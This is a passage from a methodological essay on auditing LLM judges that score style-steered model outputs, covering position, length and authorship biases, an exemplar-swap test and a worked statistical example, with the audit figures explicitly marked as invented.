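StyleCAV peaks at 0.5, but LUAR keeps rising while most of the original meaning disappears. A researcher who used only LUAR would choose the strongest steering, which gives the worst text. An LLM judge that looks only for signs of the target could make the same mistake.

Scoring fluency and relevance separately should help, but the judge also has to score them correctly. Wu and colleagues print a strongly steered answer to a request to explain natural selection. The answer describes picnics, laughter and sunshine and never mentions natural selection, yet it scores 0 for the positive concept and 2 for relevance. The example before it has the same three ratings, so this may be a copying error in the paper rather than a fault in the judge.

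AxBench also uses its judge to choose the steering strength. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on ten requests for each concept, chose the strength with the best score on five of them, and reported the score on the other five. This prevents a strength from winning through luck on particular requests, but it doesn't remove the effect of a consistent bias in the judge, which scores both halves.

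*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 steering methods and baselines and found that side effects generally grew along with the intended effect, which is another reason to check for damage. As a control, it shuffled the training examples before calculating the steering direction, so that the direction no longer represented the concept. A researcher can show her judge outputs that were steered in a shuffled direction at the same strength. If these outputs beat unsteered ones as often as the melancholy outputs do, the judge is probably responding to some general effect of steering.

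The two candidates in a steering test usually share most of their content because the same model wrote both for the same request. This stops a judge from choosing by subject, but it also leaves few differences to judge by, as GPT-4.1's results on Jangra and colleagues' pairs of model outputs showed.

Shared content doesn't rule out copying from the exemplars either. In Tran and colleagues' Reddit test, prompting Llama 3.2 3B to imitate the target author gave the highest scores on all three style embeddings. Tran and colleagues disregarded those scores because the outputs were 23 times as long as the source texts and reused much of the author's sample.

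### A simple model of a verdict

Suppose the judge compares a steered output A with an unsteered output B, using exemplars *E*. A simple model of its verdict is

ln[P(A) / P(B)] = *m*(*E*) + *q* + *l* + *s* ± *b*

P(A) and P(B) are the chances that the judge picks each text. A positive total favours the steered output.

- *m*(*E*) is how much better A matches the exemplars.
- *q* is how much better A is in the judge's general opinion.
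- *l* is the advantage A gets from its length.
- *s* is the advantage A gets from its authorship, such as being more like the judge's own writing.
- *b* is the advantage of coming first, which is added when A is first and subtracted when B is first.

The model is based on the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which every item has a strength and the log-odds that one item beats another equal the difference between their strengths. Here that difference is a sum of several parts, as it is in Dubois and colleagues' correction for length. The model is only an aid to reasoning, since nobody has shown that a judge's verdict divides into these parts.

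Swapping the order of the candidates changes only the sign of *b*. The average of the two log-odds is therefore

*m*(*E*) + *q* + *l* + *s*

and half the difference between them is *b*. This assumes that coming first helps either text by the same amount. Quality, length and authorship are all still in the average.

Suppose the steered text matches the exemplars no better than the unsteered text, so *m* is 0. Its wording makes the judge more likely to pick it, so *q* is 0.8, and *b* is 0.5. Length and authorship make no difference. The judge then picks the steered text 79% of the time when it comes first and 57% when it comes second. Averaging the log-odds across the two orders gives 0.8, or 69%. This looks like a success for the steering method, but none of the preference comes from matching the target.

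### What the exemplar swap isolates

Now suppose the researcher replaces the melancholy passages *E* with passages *E*′ that have a different quality. If the other terms stay the same, subtracting one average from the other leaves

[*m*(*E*) + *q* + *l* + *s*] − [*m*(*E*′) + *q* + *l* + *s*] = *m*(*E*) − *m*(*E*′)

Anything that doesn't depend on the exemplars cancels out, including preferences she hasn't thought of. Lee and colleagues swapped reference answers on a similar principle, though each of their swaps had a definite right verdict.

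The result is a difference between two matches, so it depends on the choice of *E*′. If she uses cheerful passages, the melancholy output should match them worse than the unsteered one does, which makes *m*(*E*′) negative and the difference larger. If she uses wistful passages, *m*(*E*′) may be positive, and the difference will understate how well the judge recognises melancholy. Passages with an unrelated quality give a more neutral comparison, but it's hard to be sure that two qualities are unrelated, so she should try several qualities.

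The other terms may also change with the exemplars. If the judge matches outputs to the exemplars by length, *l* depends on how long the exemplars are. The effect of authorship can also change. If *E*′ resembles the judge's own prose, one output may seem more familiar to the judge after it reads *E*′. Choosing two exemplar sets with similar lengths and sources reduces both problems.

A judge is harder to audit if it relies more on its own taste when the exemplars are vague. The quality term then becomes *w*(*E*) × *q*, where *w* is the weight the judge gives to general quality. Suppose the steered text matches the exemplars no better than the text it is compared with, but reads better, with *q* equal to 1. If *w* is 1 with the melancholy passages and 0.5 with a more distinctive set, the swap produces a difference of 0.5, which looks like a match to melancholy. The researcher can reduce this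 risk by comparing two steered outputs of similar quality, one for each target, because *q* is then close to 0.

A swap can also miss a real match when one text is far better than the other. If strong steering has made an output nearly incoherent, so that *q* is −4, adding a match of 1 raises its chance of winning only from 1.8% to 4.7%. In an evenly balanced pair, the same match would raise it from 50% to 73%. A researcher who tests only her strongest setting might wrongly conclude that the judge ignores the exemplars. Repeating the swap at several strengths makes this mistake less likely.

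### An audit of 200 pairs

The following figures are invented. A researcher has 200 requests, each with one output steered towards melancholy and one unsteered. Her judge gives the probability of each reply, so she averages the log-odds over both orders and records one winner for each pair. She then repeats the comparisons with suspenseful passages as the exemplars.

With the melancholy passages, the steered text wins 140 of the 200 pairs, or 70%. With the suspenseful passages, it wins 124, or 62%.

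| | Steered text wins with suspenseful exemplars | Unsteered text wins with suspenseful exemplars | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered text wins with melancholy exemplars | 110 | 30 | 140 |
| Unsteered text wins with melancholy exemplars | 14 | 46 | 60 |
| Total | 124 | 76 | 200 |

If the judge had no preference, the steered text would win about 100 pairs. It wins 40 more than that with the right exemplars and 24 more with the wrong ones, so about 60% of its apparent success doesn't depend on the target. The share is nearly the same in log-odds, which fall from 0.85 to 0.49.

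The remaining 16 wins could still be due to chance. The pairs that had the same winner both times tell her nothing about the effect of the swap, so she looks at the 44 that changed. Going from suspenseful to melancholy exemplars moved 30 verdicts towards the steered text and 14 away from it. If the exemplars had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the test statistic would be

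*z* = (30 − 14) / √(30 + 14) = 16 / √44 ≈ 2.4

A value this far from zero would occur by chance about once in 60 tests. This is McNemar's test, which Jangra and colleagues used to compare measures of style on the same cases. It accounts for the pairs being the same in both conditions. Comparing 70% with 62% as if they came from separate samples would give a *z* of only about 1.7.

The judge probably responds to the target, so it would be wrong to dismiss its verdicts entirely. But a paper that reported only the 70% would greatly exaggerate how well the steering had worked. The effect of the exemplars is eight percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.6 to 14.4.

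The 124 wins have more than one possible explanation. The judge may favor the steered text whatever the exemplars are, perhaps because it sounds less like a chatbot. Or the melancholy and suspenseful passages may both share a trait with the steered text, such as reading like a novel. Removing the exemplars can help distinguish these explanations. If the steered text still wins about 124 pairs, the judge's prior preference is probably responsible. If it wins about 100, the judge is probably matching something that both sets of exemplars share.

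If rerunning an identical prompt changes 20 verdicts, many of the 44 changes probably have nothing to do with the exemplars. Random changes don't create a false effect on average, but they make a real one harder to detect. With this much change between conditions, a test on 200 pairs would miss a true effect of eight points about one time in three. She would need about 270 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting it.

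These calculations treat the pairs as independent, but all 200 verdicts in each condition depend on the same exemplars, so one unusual passage could affect many of them. Tran and colleagues' results have a similar limitation. Their *p*-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹³⁸ for GPT-4.1's preference on the Reddit comments must have been calculated as if the comparisons were independent, even though they involve only 15 source authors and 15 target authors. The researcher can repeat her audit with several sets of melancholy passages to check that the effect doesn't come from just one set.

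### An order for the checks

Judging 200 pairs in both orders takes 1,200 calls when each pair is judged with the right exemplars, the wrong exemplars and no exemplars. A second judge doubles that to 2,400, so it makes sense to start with the checks that could make the rest unnecessary.

1. Test the judge on genuine texts, pairing held-back melancholy passages with others by the same writers. If the judge can't pick the melancholy ones, its verdicts on steered text aren't worth collecting. If it can, pair some of the genuine passages with steered outputs. A judge that usually prefers the steered outputs may be rewarding exaggeration or chatbot prose.
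2. Show every pair in both orders. Many reversals that mostly favour one position mean position bias, while an even split suggests that the outputs are too similar for this judge to separate.
3. Look separately at pairs with outputs of nearly equal length. If the steered text wins 70% of all pairs but only 52% of these, length probably explains much of its success. That is a fault unless length is part of the target.
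4. Swap the exemplars. If the steered text wins less often with the wrong ones, the judge is using at least some information about the target. If nothing changes, and the judge passed the test on genuine texts, the steering may have changed the outputs without making them more melancholy.
5. Remove the exemplars. If the steered text wins as often as it did with the right ones, the judge's prior is enough to explain the result. A large rise when the right exemplars return, but not when the wrong ones do, is good evidence that the judge is matching the target.
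6. Repeat the audit with a judge from another model family. If the exemplar swap has a similar effect on both judges, it is less likely to come from one family's preferences, although the two may still share some. If only one judge responds to the swap, the researcher should have people read the pairs on which the judges disagree before she reports a win rate from either.
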